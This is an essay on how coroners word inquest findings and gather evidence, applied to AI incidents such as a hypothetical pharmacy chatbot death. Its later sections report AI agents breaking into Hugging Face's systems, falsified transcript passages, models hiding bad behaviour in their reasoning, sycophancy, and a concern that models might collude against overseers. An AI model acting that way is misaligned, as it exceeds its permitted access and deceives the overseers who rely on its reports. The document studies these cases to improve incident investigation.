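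The Law Lords also accepted that the line between individual and systemic failings is not clear, because a sound system should catch some individual mistakes before they do harm. If one employee switched off the pharmacist's check by accident, a coroner could describe what that employee did or the system that let one person remove the check without anyone else noticing, though a full account would probably need both.

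### Neglect

Coroners may use "neglect" in either kind of inquest, even though it sounds like a finding of civil fault, because there it means only a gross failure to provide basic care. They cannot enter it as a conclusion on its own and must attach it to another, as in "natural causes, contributed to by neglect".

The narrow meaning of "neglect" has long been disputed. Michael Jamieson, whose case gave the ordinary "Jamieson inquest" its name, took his own life in prison in January 1991. The Court of Appeal's *R v North Humberside and Scunthorpe Coroner, ex parte Jamieson* records that the coroner directed the jury not to use the words "lack of care". Jamieson's brother went to court, and the judges discouraged that phrase and kept "neglect" in its traditional sense.

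The Chief Coroner distinguishes neglect from a wrong decision about treatment. A hospital that leaves a patient in obvious need unattended for a long time may well have neglected them, but a doctor who chooses the wrong drug has not, even if the choice was negligent. By that reasoning, a chat assistant's wrong answer about tablets resembles the doctor's choice of the wrong drug. A hospital would come much closer to neglect if it relied on monitoring software that raised no alarm while a helpless patient went without fluids. Writers of AI incident records would do better to avoid the word "neglect", since few of their readers will know its special meaning in inquests.

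### Unlawful killing

Unlawful killing is the hardest conclusion to reconcile with section 10(2). A coroner or jury can reach it only if the death resulted from murder, manslaughter (including corporate manslaughter) or infanticide. Causing death by dangerous driving does not qualify, and neither do health and safety offences.

In *Maughan* (2020), a majority of the Supreme Court held that the standard of proof for every short-form conclusion is the civil standard, the balance of probabilities. The Court of Appeal had earlier held that unlawful killing required the criminal standard, under which jurors have to be sure. The Chief Coroner's *Law Sheet 6* (2021) directs coroners to apply the civil standard to the facts relevant to each element of the offence.

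Gross negligence manslaughter, the form most likely to arise from a company's mistakes, has six elements:

1. The person owed the deceased a duty of care.
2. They negligently breached it.
3. The breach created a serious and obvious risk of death.
4. That risk was reasonably foreseeable at the time.
5. The breach caused the death or contributed to it more than minimally.
6. The breach was so exceptionally bad that it required criminal punishment.

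Each element can be probable without all six being probable together, as with a chain of causes. If the elements were independent and each was 80 per cent likely, the chance that all six held would be about 26 per cent. In practice, some elements, such as the duty of care, are often beyond dispute, and others tend to be proved or fail together.

Fordham's case concerned Ben Leonard, a 16-year-old Explorer Scout who fell from a cliff on the Great Orme in North Wales in August 2018. Two earlier hearings had collapsed, one because someone had misled the court and the other because material was not disclosed. In February 2024, after 32 days of hearings, a jury recorded "Unlawful killing by the Explorer Scout Leader and Assistant Explorer Scout Leader". It added that neglect by the Scout Association had contributed to Ben's death.

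The two leaders asked the High Court to quash the conclusion. They argued, among other things, that coroners and juries must do everything possible to avoid appearing to find an identifiable person liable. Fordham rejected this. In his view, the jury had decided how Ben died without determining anyone's liability, even though it had applied the elements of a crime to two identifiable people.

5 Essex Chambers' newsletter *Maughan Special* (2023) argues that a conclusion of unlawful killing "amounts to more than the factual findings upon which it depends", because gross negligence involves a value judgment. The Chief Coroner acknowledges that lawyers debate gross negligence and corporate cases, but takes the view that such conclusions are lawful.

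The objection seems right about what a jury does, since no list of facts about a walk up a headland can settle whether a leader's conduct was exceptionally bad. Fordham answers, also correctly, that only a criminal court can convict and only a civil court can award damages. It is odd, though, that a coroner may not write that a scout leader was negligent, while a jury may write "unlawful killing" after finding all six elements, one of which is a negligent breach of duty. Fordham expected the public to understand that an inquest determines no liability, and added that the court "will doubtless continue to repeat it".

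The public may need repeated reminders that an inquest's conclusion does not decide liability. Andrew Hill was the pilot in the Shoreham air show crash, which killed 11 people. A criminal jury acquitted him of manslaughter in March 2019. According to Brighton and Hove News, he later asked the coroner, Penelope Schofield, to rule out a conclusion of unlawful killing. She refused, and in 2022 she concluded that the victims had been unlawfully killed. The two outcomes are consistent because she did not have to be sure, as the criminal jury did, but an acquitted man might understandably object.

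Schofield also conducted an inquest in which an automated system was central. Three British passengers were among the 157 people who died when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. After a sensor failed, the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down and put the aircraft into a dive. Temple Garden Chambers' *Inquest into three deaths on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 concludes* (2023) reports that she gave a narrative conclusion that the three were unlawfully killed. BBC News' *Boeing 737 crash* reports her findings that the crash resulted from a series of failures in the development and operation of MCAS, and that two Boeing employees had deliberately deceived regulators and airlines about it. Her conclusion did not change the immunity from prosecution that Boeing had already obtained in the United States, under an agreement that cost it $2.5 billion.

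Schofield directed her criticism at Boeing. Irwin Mitchell's *Families Call For Action After Inquest Rules British Passengers On Boeing Flight*, from the families' solicitors, quotes her description of Boeing's conduct as "truly exceptionally bad". In *Boeing Hides Behind Pilots as Gross Manslaughter is Attached to 737 Max*, the aviation journalist Negroni lists the failures she identified, including that Boeing did not understand how pilots would respond to MCAS and did not provide a backup for the sensor reading. 7BR's *Richard Baker KC represents victims families in Boeing crash inquest* (2023), from the families' barristers, says that the airline had asked Boeing for training information after an earlier crash and received an incomplete answer. Schofield found that the missing information would have "significantly altered the outcome".

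The pharmacy death would probably not lead to the same conclusion. The coroner would need to find that switching off the check for a weekend created an obvious risk of death and was exceptionally bad, not just unwise. The coroner could find this if the chain's staff had seen several dangerous replies that week and removed the check anyway to save money.

### Names and roles

For most deaths, section 10(2) does not stop a coroner from naming a person or company on the Record, as long as the entry does not appear to decide liability. But coroners generally leave names out by custom. The four statutory questions do not include who was at fault, so a Record can be complete without names.

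In 2009, My Care (UK) Ltd brought a claim over a coroner's decision to name it in a report on preventing future deaths. It argued that anyone who read the report alongside the Record would think the coroner had found the company liable. UK Inquest Law Blog's *Identifying the perpetrator of an unlawful killing by their role is permissible* describes how two judges in turn refused to let the claim proceed. One of them distinguished causal responsibility from a finding of civil liability, and thought the coroner could lawfully have named the company on the Record itself. The decision does not bind other courts, but a record of an AI incident needs the same distinction.

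The exception is unlawful killing, where the Chief Coroner treats naming the person responsible as a breach of section 10(2), although a coroner may identify them by role. UK Inquest Law Blog argues that if unlawful killing is not a finding of criminal liability, nothing prevents the coroner from also giving the name. That follows from Fordham's reasoning, but he did not need to decide the point, and he cited with approval the guidance against naming.

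Fordham's reasons for allowing roles apply well to AI. Several people had supervised Ben Leonard's trip, and without roles the Record would have cast suspicion on all of them, including an assistant leader whom nobody accused. "The law does not mandate ambiguity," he wrote, giving the example of a jury that should be able to identify which driver it means in a crash involving several vehicles. "The developer" and "the deployer" distinguish the parties in the same way in an AI incident record. These terms won't keep a company anonymous if everyone knows whose product it was, just as "Explorer Scout Leader" did not keep that leader anonymous.

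### Four wordings of the pharmacy death

A short-form version of the pharmacy patient's Record might have "from a stomach bleed after taking a blood-thinning medicine" in Part 3 and "accident" in Part 4. This is lawful and easy to count, but it leaves out the assistant.

A neutral narrative, suitable for an ordinary inquest, could be:

> On Saturday she asked a pharmacy's chat assistant whether she could restart a blood-thinning medicine that her doctor had stopped. The assistant generated an instruction to restart it at her usual dose. The pharmacy had switched off pharmacist checks of such replies for the weekend, and no pharmacist read this one. She took the tablets. They contributed to a stomach bleed, and she died of it on Monday.

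"After" in the short-form version gives only the order of events, whereas "contributed to" is a causal finding and needs evidence from a pathologist. "Check" is better than "safeguard" because a safeguard by definition protects people, and the coroner would have to establish that this one did. The narrative mentions the missing check, on the assumption that a pharmacist would probably have prevented the harm. It omits the woman's silence about the earlier bleed because nobody has yet tested whether that affected the reply.

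A judgmental narrative would be lawful only in a Middleton inquest. Suppose, then, that she was a prisoner and that the prison's health service ran the same assistant:

> She died in part because the assistant generated a reply that was unsuitable for a patient whose doctor had stopped the medicine, and because the prison's arrangements for checking replies were inadequate.

A coroner who writes "unsuitable" or "inadequate" is comparing what happened with what should have happened, and would need evidence about both. By writing "arrangements", the coroner criticises the system rather than whoever switched off the check. The sentence leaves out the Saturday and the dose, which could go in Part 3.

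The last version would be unlawful in any inquest:

> The pharmacy negligently switched off a safeguard. The developer breached its duty of care by supplying a defective model, which decided to ignore her doctor's advice and killed her.

"Negligently" and "breached its duty of care" are conclusions for a civil court to reach. "Defective" is less clear-cut, because the Law Lords themselves wrote of defects in a system. But a producer's liability for a product can depend on whether it was defective, so a careful coroner would choose another word. "Killed her" leaves out every other cause. The evidence does not support "decided to ignore", though the phrase hardly breaches section 10(2), since a model cannot be liable for anything.

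### Verbs and missing subjects

"Decided" implies that the model chose between alternatives, and "ignored" implies that it noticed advice and disregarded it. The pharmacy log contains a message and a reply, which don't show that either of these things happened inside the model. They are enough to support "generated". The BBC also described the Boeing crash without mental verbs, writing that MCAS "deployed at the wrong time and pushed the aircraft" into a dive.

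Plainer verbs are easier to find for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. "The agent deleted the files" describes an effect that anyone can verify. If the agent had written out a plan to delete them, the record can quote the plan and give the time of the command that followed. Readers can then judge whether to call that a decision. "Malfunctioned" needs as much care as "decided" because it implies that the system was built to do something else. Using it would require evidence of what the developer had intended and tested for.

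Passives cause the opposite problem by leaving out people who did act. "The check had been switched off" omits the pharmacy chain, and "the model was trained on medical text" omits the developer. Active phrases such as "a configuration change occurred" also leave out whoever made the change. The jury at Ben Leonard's inquest recorded that there was "no brief, instructions or written risk assessment done", which leaves the reader to work out whose job that was. Elsewhere it identified the person, stating that the Assistant Explorer Scout Leader "did not give any instructions to regroup".

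A neutral verb with a clear subject, as in "the pharmacy switched off the check", is better for an AI incident record, and the courts' rules permit it. This wording is less accusing than many people fear, and more useful to other pharmacies. If the evidence shows only that an unidentified employee changed the setting, the record can state that.

### Why narratives are hard to count

The neutral narrative above is much more informative than "accident", but much harder to put into a table. This is the main drawback of narratives, and it is partly why the Chief Coroner prefers short forms.

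Ambiguous wording in a narrative can distort suicide statistics, because the Office for National Statistics (ONS) classifies each death from what the coroner wrote. According to the Chief Coroner's July 2025 guidance, the ONS records intentional self-harm if the conclusion is "suicide", or if a narrative clearly states that the person intentionally inflicted the fatal act on themselves. The narrative need not show that they meant to die. If the wording is ambiguous, the ONS records an accident.

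Suppose two areas each have 100 deaths by suicide. In the first, the coroner writes "suicide" every time. In the second, the coroner writes "suicide" 70 times and a narrative 30 times, and 20 of the narratives describe the act without stating that it was deliberate. The official figures would show 100 deaths from intentional self-harm in the first area and 80 in the second, and a health department might investigate why the second area seemed to be doing better.

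The Ministry of Justice and the ONS also count suicides differently. The ministry's *Guide to coroners statistics* (2021) explains that the ministry counts coroners' conclusions of suicide, while the ONS also includes deaths from injury or poisoning of undetermined intent among people aged 15 and over. A death can therefore appear in the ONS suicide figures even though no coroner concluded that it was suicide. A similar death with a vague narrative may be counted as an accident.

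Clearer wording would solve part of the problem. A coroner can write "suicide" in a narrative and then explain the circumstances. A coroner may also give a jury a short list of written questions, and the questions and answers then form the narrative. Answers to the same questions are far easier to compare than free text, but coroners write new questions for each case.

### Reading coroners' reports by machine

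Language models offer another way to count free text. *Automating Thematic Review of Prevention of Future Deaths Reports* (Osian, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested one on prevention reports, which coroners send to organisations that could reduce a risk of future deaths. ONS staff had found 37 cases by hand for a published review of child suicides in these reports. Osian and colleagues tried to repeat the review with PFD Toolkit, open-source software that downloads the reports, extracts text from scanned pages and asks a language model questions about each report. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

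The software checked whether each of 4,249 reports published between July 2013 and November 2023 concerned the suicide of someone aged 18 or under, then sorted the matching reports by recipient and by 23 kinds of concern. This took 8 minutes and 16 seconds. It found 72 child suicides, but ten of those came from before January 2015, when the ONS review began. Over the period both covered, the software found 62 and the ONS found 37. Missing labels may explain some of the difference, since about 70 per cent of reports on the judiciary's website have no category label. The ONS has not released its list, so nobody can check which cases each method missed.

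To test the software's accuracy, three clinicians read 144 reports without seeing its classifications. The software had classified half of them as child suicides and rejected the other half. After the clinicians had settled their own disagreements, their answers matched the software's on 91 per cent of the reports. Osian and colleagues also give a kappa of 0.82, which corrects for chance agreement. Because the software had accepted exactly half of the sample, clinicians answering at random would have matched it 50 per cent of the time. The actual match was 41 points higher, out of a possible 50, which gives 0.82.

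This is good evidence that the cases the software found were mostly real. It is weaker evidence about the cases the software missed, because the clinicians saw only 72 of the 4,177 reports it rejected. If one of those 72 was a child suicide, and the sample was typical of the rest, the software would have missed about 58.

The sorting by concern also suggests what such a tool could do for AI incidents. Of the 72 reports, 41 mentioned procedures that were inadequate or that staff had not followed, and 4 mentioned internet content and controls. A researcher could add a category for chatbots and run the software again the same afternoon. But Osian and colleagues did not measure how accurately the software assigned these concerns, because the clinicians judged only whether each report was about a child suicide.

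Prevention reports are also easier to obtain than conclusions because the judiciary publishes them online. Anyone studying narratives would normally have to ask coroners' offices for individual Records. Software cannot recover facts that the coroner left out, however. For example, coroners do not have to give the dead person's age in a prevention report, so some child suicides may be impossible to identify from the text.

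### Categories for AI incidents

People who collect reports of AI incidents have mostly started with categories. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, lists an alleged developer, an alleged deployer and the parties allegedly harmed for each incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy body, published a common reporting framework in 2025 with separate entries for details such as the type of harm and its severity. Both let people count incidents across many companies, which a collection of narratives would not.

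The database deals with liability by naming companies and putting "alleged" in front, while a coroner usually leaves out the name and makes a definite finding. "Alleged" is sensible for a collection that has not investigated anything. But the word covers everything from a rumour to a signed admission, so it would be a poor substitute for a finding once someone had examined the logs.

The ONS rule of counting ambiguous narratives as accidents by default turns unclear writing into a false statistic. A default of "user error" or "model error" would do the same for AI, so unclear cases need their own category. For the pharmacy death, a record could combine the neutral narrative with a few fixed entries: death, medicines advice, no human check, reply a probable cause. A researcher could count the entries and check them against the narrative.

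## Getting evidence of what the system did

The neutral account of the pharmacy death depends on facts that only the pharmacy chain could supply: the assistant's exact reply, the weekend setting, and that no pharmacist read the message. The coroner has to find out who holds such facts and get that person or organisation to hand over the evidence.

### Documents, witnesses and the right not to answer

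Under Schedule 5 to the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, a coroner can require someone, by written notice, to give evidence at the inquest, hand over documents or produce an object for testing. The coroner can also require a written statement before the hearing. The recipient may object that the demand is unreasonable or impossible to meet, and may withhold anything that a civil court could not make them produce, such as their lawyers' advice. Ignoring a notice without a reasonable excuse can bring a fine of up to £1,000, and deliberately destroying or hiding evidence is a crime.

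Coroners usually ask for documents before demanding them. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance No.46* (2025), on children's use of online services, the Chief Coroner repeats earlier advice to seek documents by agreement first unless the circumstances are exceptional.

Under rule 22 of the Coroners (Inquests) Rules 2013, witnesses need not answer a question if the answer would tend to incriminate them, and the coroner must tell them so when such a question comes up. They must still attend and answer every other question, even if the answer would help a family to sue.

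The employee who switched off the pharmacist's check could decline to say whether he had seen dangerous replies that week, since a "yes" might support a charge of gross negligence manslaughter. The coroner could put the same question to a colleague who ran no such risk. The chain's record of the setting might be better evidence than either person's answer, because it would show when the setting was changed and from which account.

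A bigger difficulty for AI incidents is that a coroner cannot compel anyone abroad to provide evidence. The pharmacy chain is in England, but the developer of its model could easily be American.

### The Leo Barber inquest

Leo Barber was 16 when he took his own life in November 2023. His mental health had deteriorated severely over the summer and autumn, and he was living at home under the care of a crisis team. In August he had used his Gmail address to open an account on a forum where people discuss suicide. Edmund Gritt, an assistant coroner in South London, wanted evidence of what Leo had been doing online.

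Since April 2024, coroners investigating a child's death have been able to get information from online services through Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The coroner sends Ofcom a Schedule 5 notice, and Ofcom can then use section 101 of the Online Safety Act 2023 to demand the information from the service. Ofcom can ask what the child saw, what the child did with it, and how it reached the child, including through algorithms. In Molly Russell's case, the figures did not separate the posts Instagram recommended from those she had looked for, a distinction that section 101 would now let a coroner pursue.

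Gritt used this route to seek evidence from Google but received none. According to *Leo Barber: Prevention of future deaths report* (Gritt, 2025), Google said that the data belonged to Google LLC, a company outside the jurisdiction, and that American law forbade it to comply. Gritt took no view on whether Google was right about the law.

The inquiry could continue only because Leo's parents had what they believed were his usernames and passwords, and gave them to the police, who used them to examine his activity. Without this "happenstance", Gritt wrote, the investigation would have been "frustrated and incomplete" on a matter of grave concern.

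Gritt found that Leo was probably already suicidal when he came to the forum. He saw no posts that directly encouraged Leo to end his life, but he thought that a very vulnerable person could find approval there, and that this had probably reinforced Leo's decision. Leo's posts showed that he had read other material on the site, but nobody could establish what it was. The Record of Inquest gives the conclusion as suicide and states that exposure to the forum contributed to Leo's actions. Gritt also found that clinicians had missed an opportunity by not carrying out a structured risk assessment after an incident the week before, according to Garden Court North's *Inquest into self-inflicted death of 16-year-old Leo Barber finds missed opportunity*, from the family's barristers.

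Gritt could make a finding about the forum on incomplete evidence because the causal test required him to decide only whether the forum probably contributed. He still needed some of the posts to decide that, and he had them because a teenager's parents happened to know their son's passwords.

### Google's reply

Gritt sent Google a report asking it to act, and the company had to answer by 4 December 2025. Google (2025) replied on 3 December that the report did not suggest Leo had found the forum through Google Search, and that the forum alone decides who can open an account. Both points are fair, but neither explains why Google supplied no data.

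The company wrote that Google LLC controls UK users' information and must obey the Stored Communications Act, a US federal law that bars providers from disclosing stored content except in limited circumstances. It had told Ofcom that it could not comply with a formal notice, "if one had been issued". This wording suggests that Ofcom never issued one. If so, nobody has tested whether Google would have defied a formal demand or what Ofcom could have done about it. In the letter, the company explained only why Google could not produce content. It did not discuss other account records, such as login times, which might have been useful if Ofcom had asked for them.

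Google listed other ways to obtain a user's data. Police can use agreements between the UK and the US in criminal cases, and relatives can apply for an American court order, for which Google provides a template. Users can also nominate someone to receive parts of their data after they die. None of these is much use to a coroner, who is not prosecuting anyone. The coroner would have to rely on a bereaved family going to court in another country, or on the user having nominated someone, which few 16-year-olds do.

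The Molly Rose Foundation (2025) cited the case when it asked the government to extend a proposed duty of candour to technology firms. Such a duty might stop a company from being evasive, but it would not by itself resolve a conflict with American law.

It is hard to tell how unusual Google's refusal was. Ofcom's *Section 101 requests and section 163 of the Online Safety Act* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, counts only 13 coroners' requests for disclosure between April 2024 and May 2026. Four of them came from Greater Lincolnshire in a single month, so they may all concern one death. Ofcom states that the services supplied all or part of the information every time. One of the two requests in 2025 came from South London and was presumably Gritt's, yet he got nothing from Google. Ofcom does not name the services, and it counted only cases where it had issued a formal notice,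 so a company that refused beforehand might not be included.

American developers might make the same objection if a coroner asked them for the record of a conversation with a chatbot. They would first have to show that the Stored Communications Act protects a conversation with software as it protects an email. In the pharmacy case, the coroner could avoid the argument by asking the chain for its own copy of the log.

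### Preserving a dead child's data

A coroner can't obtain data that a service has already deleted. Since 30 September 2025, a coroner investigating a child's death has been able to ask Ofcom to send services a data preservation notice. A service that receives one must keep what it holds about the child for a year, and the coroner can extend this by up to six months at a time. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted statement on consultation on data preservation notices* lists content, metadata, searches, friend lists and followed channels among the data covered. The notice only preserves the data, so the coroner must make a separate request to see it.

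The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary guidance urges coroners to act early, because some services delete data very quickly. Coroners should ask the family about the child's accounts whenever they cannot rule out that online activity is relevant, and the family need not be certain of the details. But a notice may fail if the child used an account that nobody knew about.

Ellen Roome campaigned for a stronger rule after her son Julian Sweeney, known as Jools, died in April 2022, aged 14. Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* (2026) reports that the final inquest hearing lasted less than half an hour. A police officer had asked TikTok for data, but TikTok wanted a court order, which she could not get because she was not investigating a serious enough crime. In July 2026 the High Court ordered a fresh inquest, partly because the first had done so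 little to investigate Jools's use of social media. TikTok confirmed that it still had some of the data.

Having the data did not guarantee that anyone would look at it. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records Baroness Kidron telling the House of Lords in January that police had downloaded Jools's data in 2022 and were only now beginning to examine it. She also complained that coroners were not routinely asking for preservation notices. Requests to Ofcom then rose from 13 in January to 36 in February and 44 in March, but there were none in April or May. Services complied with all 119 requests made between September 2025 and May 2026.

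Section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), known as Jools' Law, makes early preservation of online data the default. A senior coroner who learns that the body of a child aged 5 to 17 is in their area must notify Ofcom within five working days, unless the coroner has no duty to investigate the death or online data is irrelevant to it. Ofcom then orders the data to be preserved, initially for six months. Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but the government had not brought the main duty into force by late July, when Doughty Street Chambers wrote about it.

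### Which chatbots the law covers

These powers apply only to services that the Online Safety Act regulates, and many chatbots fall outside it. The law firm RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) summarises Ofcom's view that the Act covers a chatbot if it lets users interact with one another, searches the internet or publishes pornographic content. Two ministers acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the Act does not regulate chatbots that draw answers only from their underlying model and have no means of sharing content.

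A coroner's access to a child's conversation with a chatbot may therefore depend on whether the chatbot could also search the web. That makes little sense as a rule about evidence, because a child can confide just as much in a chatbot that cannot search.

The government now has the power to bring the remaining chatbots under the Act by regulations. According to Hanson and Levitt, ministers could also give Ofcom powers over these chatbots similar to its existing ones, including powers to gather information. When the bill became law, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) described AI chatbots as "set to be" brought within the rules on illegal content. Coroners would benefit only if the regulations also dealt with evidence from dead children's accounts.

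None of this would help in the pharmacy patient's case, because she was an adult. The coroner would have to write to the chain quickly, using the ordinary Schedule 5 powers if necessary. If the chain deleted chats after 90 days and nobody told it to stop, the log would be gone about four months before the end of an average inquest, which takes 31 weeks.

Under section 163 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can write a report for a coroner about an adult's death, but it cannot use section 101 to get the information for it. By July 2026 Ofcom had issued no such reports. The inquiry into the Southport attack also found that inquiries' powers to obtain social media data were inadequate, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026).

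### Who can give evidence for an AI system

The model cannot be a witness. It cannot take an oath, and it would have no record of what it told the patient unless the product saved the conversation and supplied it again. If the coroner typed "Why did you tell her to restart?", the model would generate a new and probably plausible answer, and it might do the same for advice it had never given.

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and a log may preserve it. This reasoning is unreliable evidence because penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide its bad behaviour, according to research cited in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). A coroner could still quote the text as something the model generated before its reply, and look for other evidence that it affected the reply.

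People have to give the rest of the evidence, and each knows only part of it. The chain's pharmacy manager could explain how the check normally worked. Someone from its IT department could produce the log and confirm that nobody had edited it. A police officer might give the log evidence instead, as happened at the inquest into Luca Cella Walker's death, but an officer who reads out a conversation cannot explain how the software produced it.

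An engineer from the developer would know far more about the model, but might not know why it gave this reply. Ezell and colleagues describe OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, after which the model flattered users too much. OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination. A truthful engineer might have to give the coroner a similarly uncertain answer.

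The coroner would therefore probably want an independent expert too, especially because the engineer's employer could face a claim. But an expert who has never worked for the developer can't add much to what the engineer said without examining the developer's records or the model itself.

### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep three kinds of evidence for investigators: activity logs, documentation of the system with access to it, and information about the tools that it used. They had in mind AI agents, but the advice also suits a chat assistant. For the pharmacy death, the coroner's request could include:

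1. **The full log.** It should contain the patient's messages, the replies and their times, along with anything that the chain's software added before passing her message to the model.
2. **The exact model version.** Developers often update a model without changing the product's name. If the developer replaced it on the Sunday, anyone testing the assistant on the Monday would be testing different software.
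3. **The system prompt.** This is the standing text that the chain gave the model, and the coroner needs Saturday's wording. In May 2025, after a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, it brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
4. **The sampling settings.** These control how often the software picks a less likely continuation. Without them, an expert could not tell whether the reply was typical of the model or a rare accident of chance.
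5. **The tool records.** Suppose the assistant could look up a patient's medical record, and the lookup failed that Saturday. The failure might then belong in the account of her death, and the model's training might explain less of the reply.
6. **The history of the pharmacist's check.** The coroner needs to know who changed the setting, when they did it and who approved it.

The fifth item resembles an example from Ezell and colleagues, in which a customer support agent normally checks a customer's past orders but gives generic advice when it has made too many requests to the order system. The reply alone might not show that the lookup had gone wrong.

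Some of this evidence disappears almost at once. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out that software seldom saves the complete text assembled for the model, or the numbers inside the model while it runs. They advise investigators to first collect the accessible evidence that will vanish soonest. In the pharmacy case, that means the chat log and the weekend's settings, since the developer will probably still have its training records a year later.

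They also note that developers can change a model without telling the companies using it, and that investigators have no established way to verify which version was running. The coroner may have to rely on the developer to say which version it was.

A coroner can save everyone time by asking for a description of a system instead of the system itself. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary guidance suggests that a coroner who doesn't need a recommender system's code could ask how the system operates. This works well when engineers know the rules the software follows. A description of how a language model is supposed to handle questions about stopped medicines is much less useful, because the coroner is investigating a reply that didn't match that description.

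### No agreed method for finding causes

Even with all six items, investigators would have no standard method for working out what caused the reply. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing frameworks and finds that they define, classify, monitor and report incidents inconsistently, which makes records hard to compare and any analysis of causes less reliable. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to preserve both technical evidence, such as agents' actions and changes to their permissions, and organisational evidence, such as design changes and approvals. An investigator with only the technical evidence could establish that the pharmacist's check was off but might not learn why.

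The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme for classifying AI incidents requires whoever records a technical cause to mark it as "known" or "potential", a distinction coroners would recognise. This lets the record include possible causes without presenting them as findings, although "known" requires more certainty than the coroner's "probable". The AI Incident Database hosts this scheme and several others, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

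Logs are also of little use if nobody notices the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The pharmacy's software might not register a problem when it told the patient to restart her tablets. A relative might be the first to notice, after finding the conversation on her phone.

Logs contain other people's private questions, so a chain that stored every conversation indefinitely in case of an inquest would hold a very sensitive record of its customers' health. It would probably be better to keep logs for a shorter period and require the chain to stop deleting them after a serious incident.

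### What each level of access allows

How much an investigator can find out depends on what they can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access:

| Access | Usual holder | Evidence | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The developer | Weights, training data and training records | Test whether particular training data is linked to the behaviour |
| Grey-box | The deployer | Logs, system prompts, retrieved documents and tool records | Reconstruct events and replay the parts it controls |
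| Black-box | An outside investigator | Inputs, outputs and timing | Send test messages and draw tentative conclusions |

They illustrate the levels with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Someone may have tampered with its training data or the documents it consults, or the developer may have updated the model. The firm can check the documents and its logs but cannot look inside the model. The developer can investigate the training data. A regulator who can see only the harmful advice has to experiment from outside and can be much less confident in the result.

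The levels often mix. For example, an investigator may have a model's weights without its training data, or logs without the system prompt. A coroner would probably begin with black-box access to the pharmacy assistant, by reading the conversation on the patient's phone. A notice to the pharmacy chain would add most of the grey-box evidence. If the developer were abroad, white-box evidence would depend on its cooperation.

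Grey-box evidence and a pathologist's opinion would be enough for nearly everything in the neutral narrative of the pharmacy death. The chain's records would show what the assistant generated and that no pharmacist read it. The coroner would need the developer only to explain why the model tended to give such replies. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep useful records of AI incidents, because deployers are more numerous than developers and often easier to reach. But records could also describe deployers' settings in detail and include almost nothing about training, just because nobody could get the evidence.

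Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard arrangement for developers to disclose evidence to outsiders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### The outside review of OpenAI's agent incident

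A review published in August 2026 shows how much a developer may disclose voluntarily. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR.

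Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt expected to spend two days at OpenAI and spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI to analyse the material.

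The second and third visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI had first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have missed agents whose activity looked different. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. The reviewers then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to a transcript, and concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. A coroner who received a company's own selection of documents would do well to ask for a similar check.

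However, many transcripts lacked small parts, and the reviewers found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of them. A log is weaker evidence if the AI system can alter it, so deployers should keep a copy where the system cannot reach it.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the reviewers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the online forum LessWrong objected that this method would fail badly if the models were cooperating against their overseers. The reviewers saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying, but having a different company's model repeat part of the work would have been a sensible precaution.

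OpenAI set tight limits on the review. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The reviewers could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said that even its own researchers could not use it. The reviewers agreed to answer seven questions, about matters such as the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events and the agents' reasoning. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The review's scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

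OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The reviewers stated on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this had affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

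A coroner would not accept those terms, because coroners set the scope of their own inquests and a company involved in a death cannot edit the Record. Yet Gritt got nothing from Google despite having a legal power, while three people without one got over a thousand transcripts from OpenAI. An invitation from an American developer may currently produce more evidence than a coroner's notice. But companies choose whether to send an invitation, and those with more to hide are less likely to do so. Proposals for a standing AI investigator try to deal with this problem.

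### How the reviewers and OpenAI worded the causes

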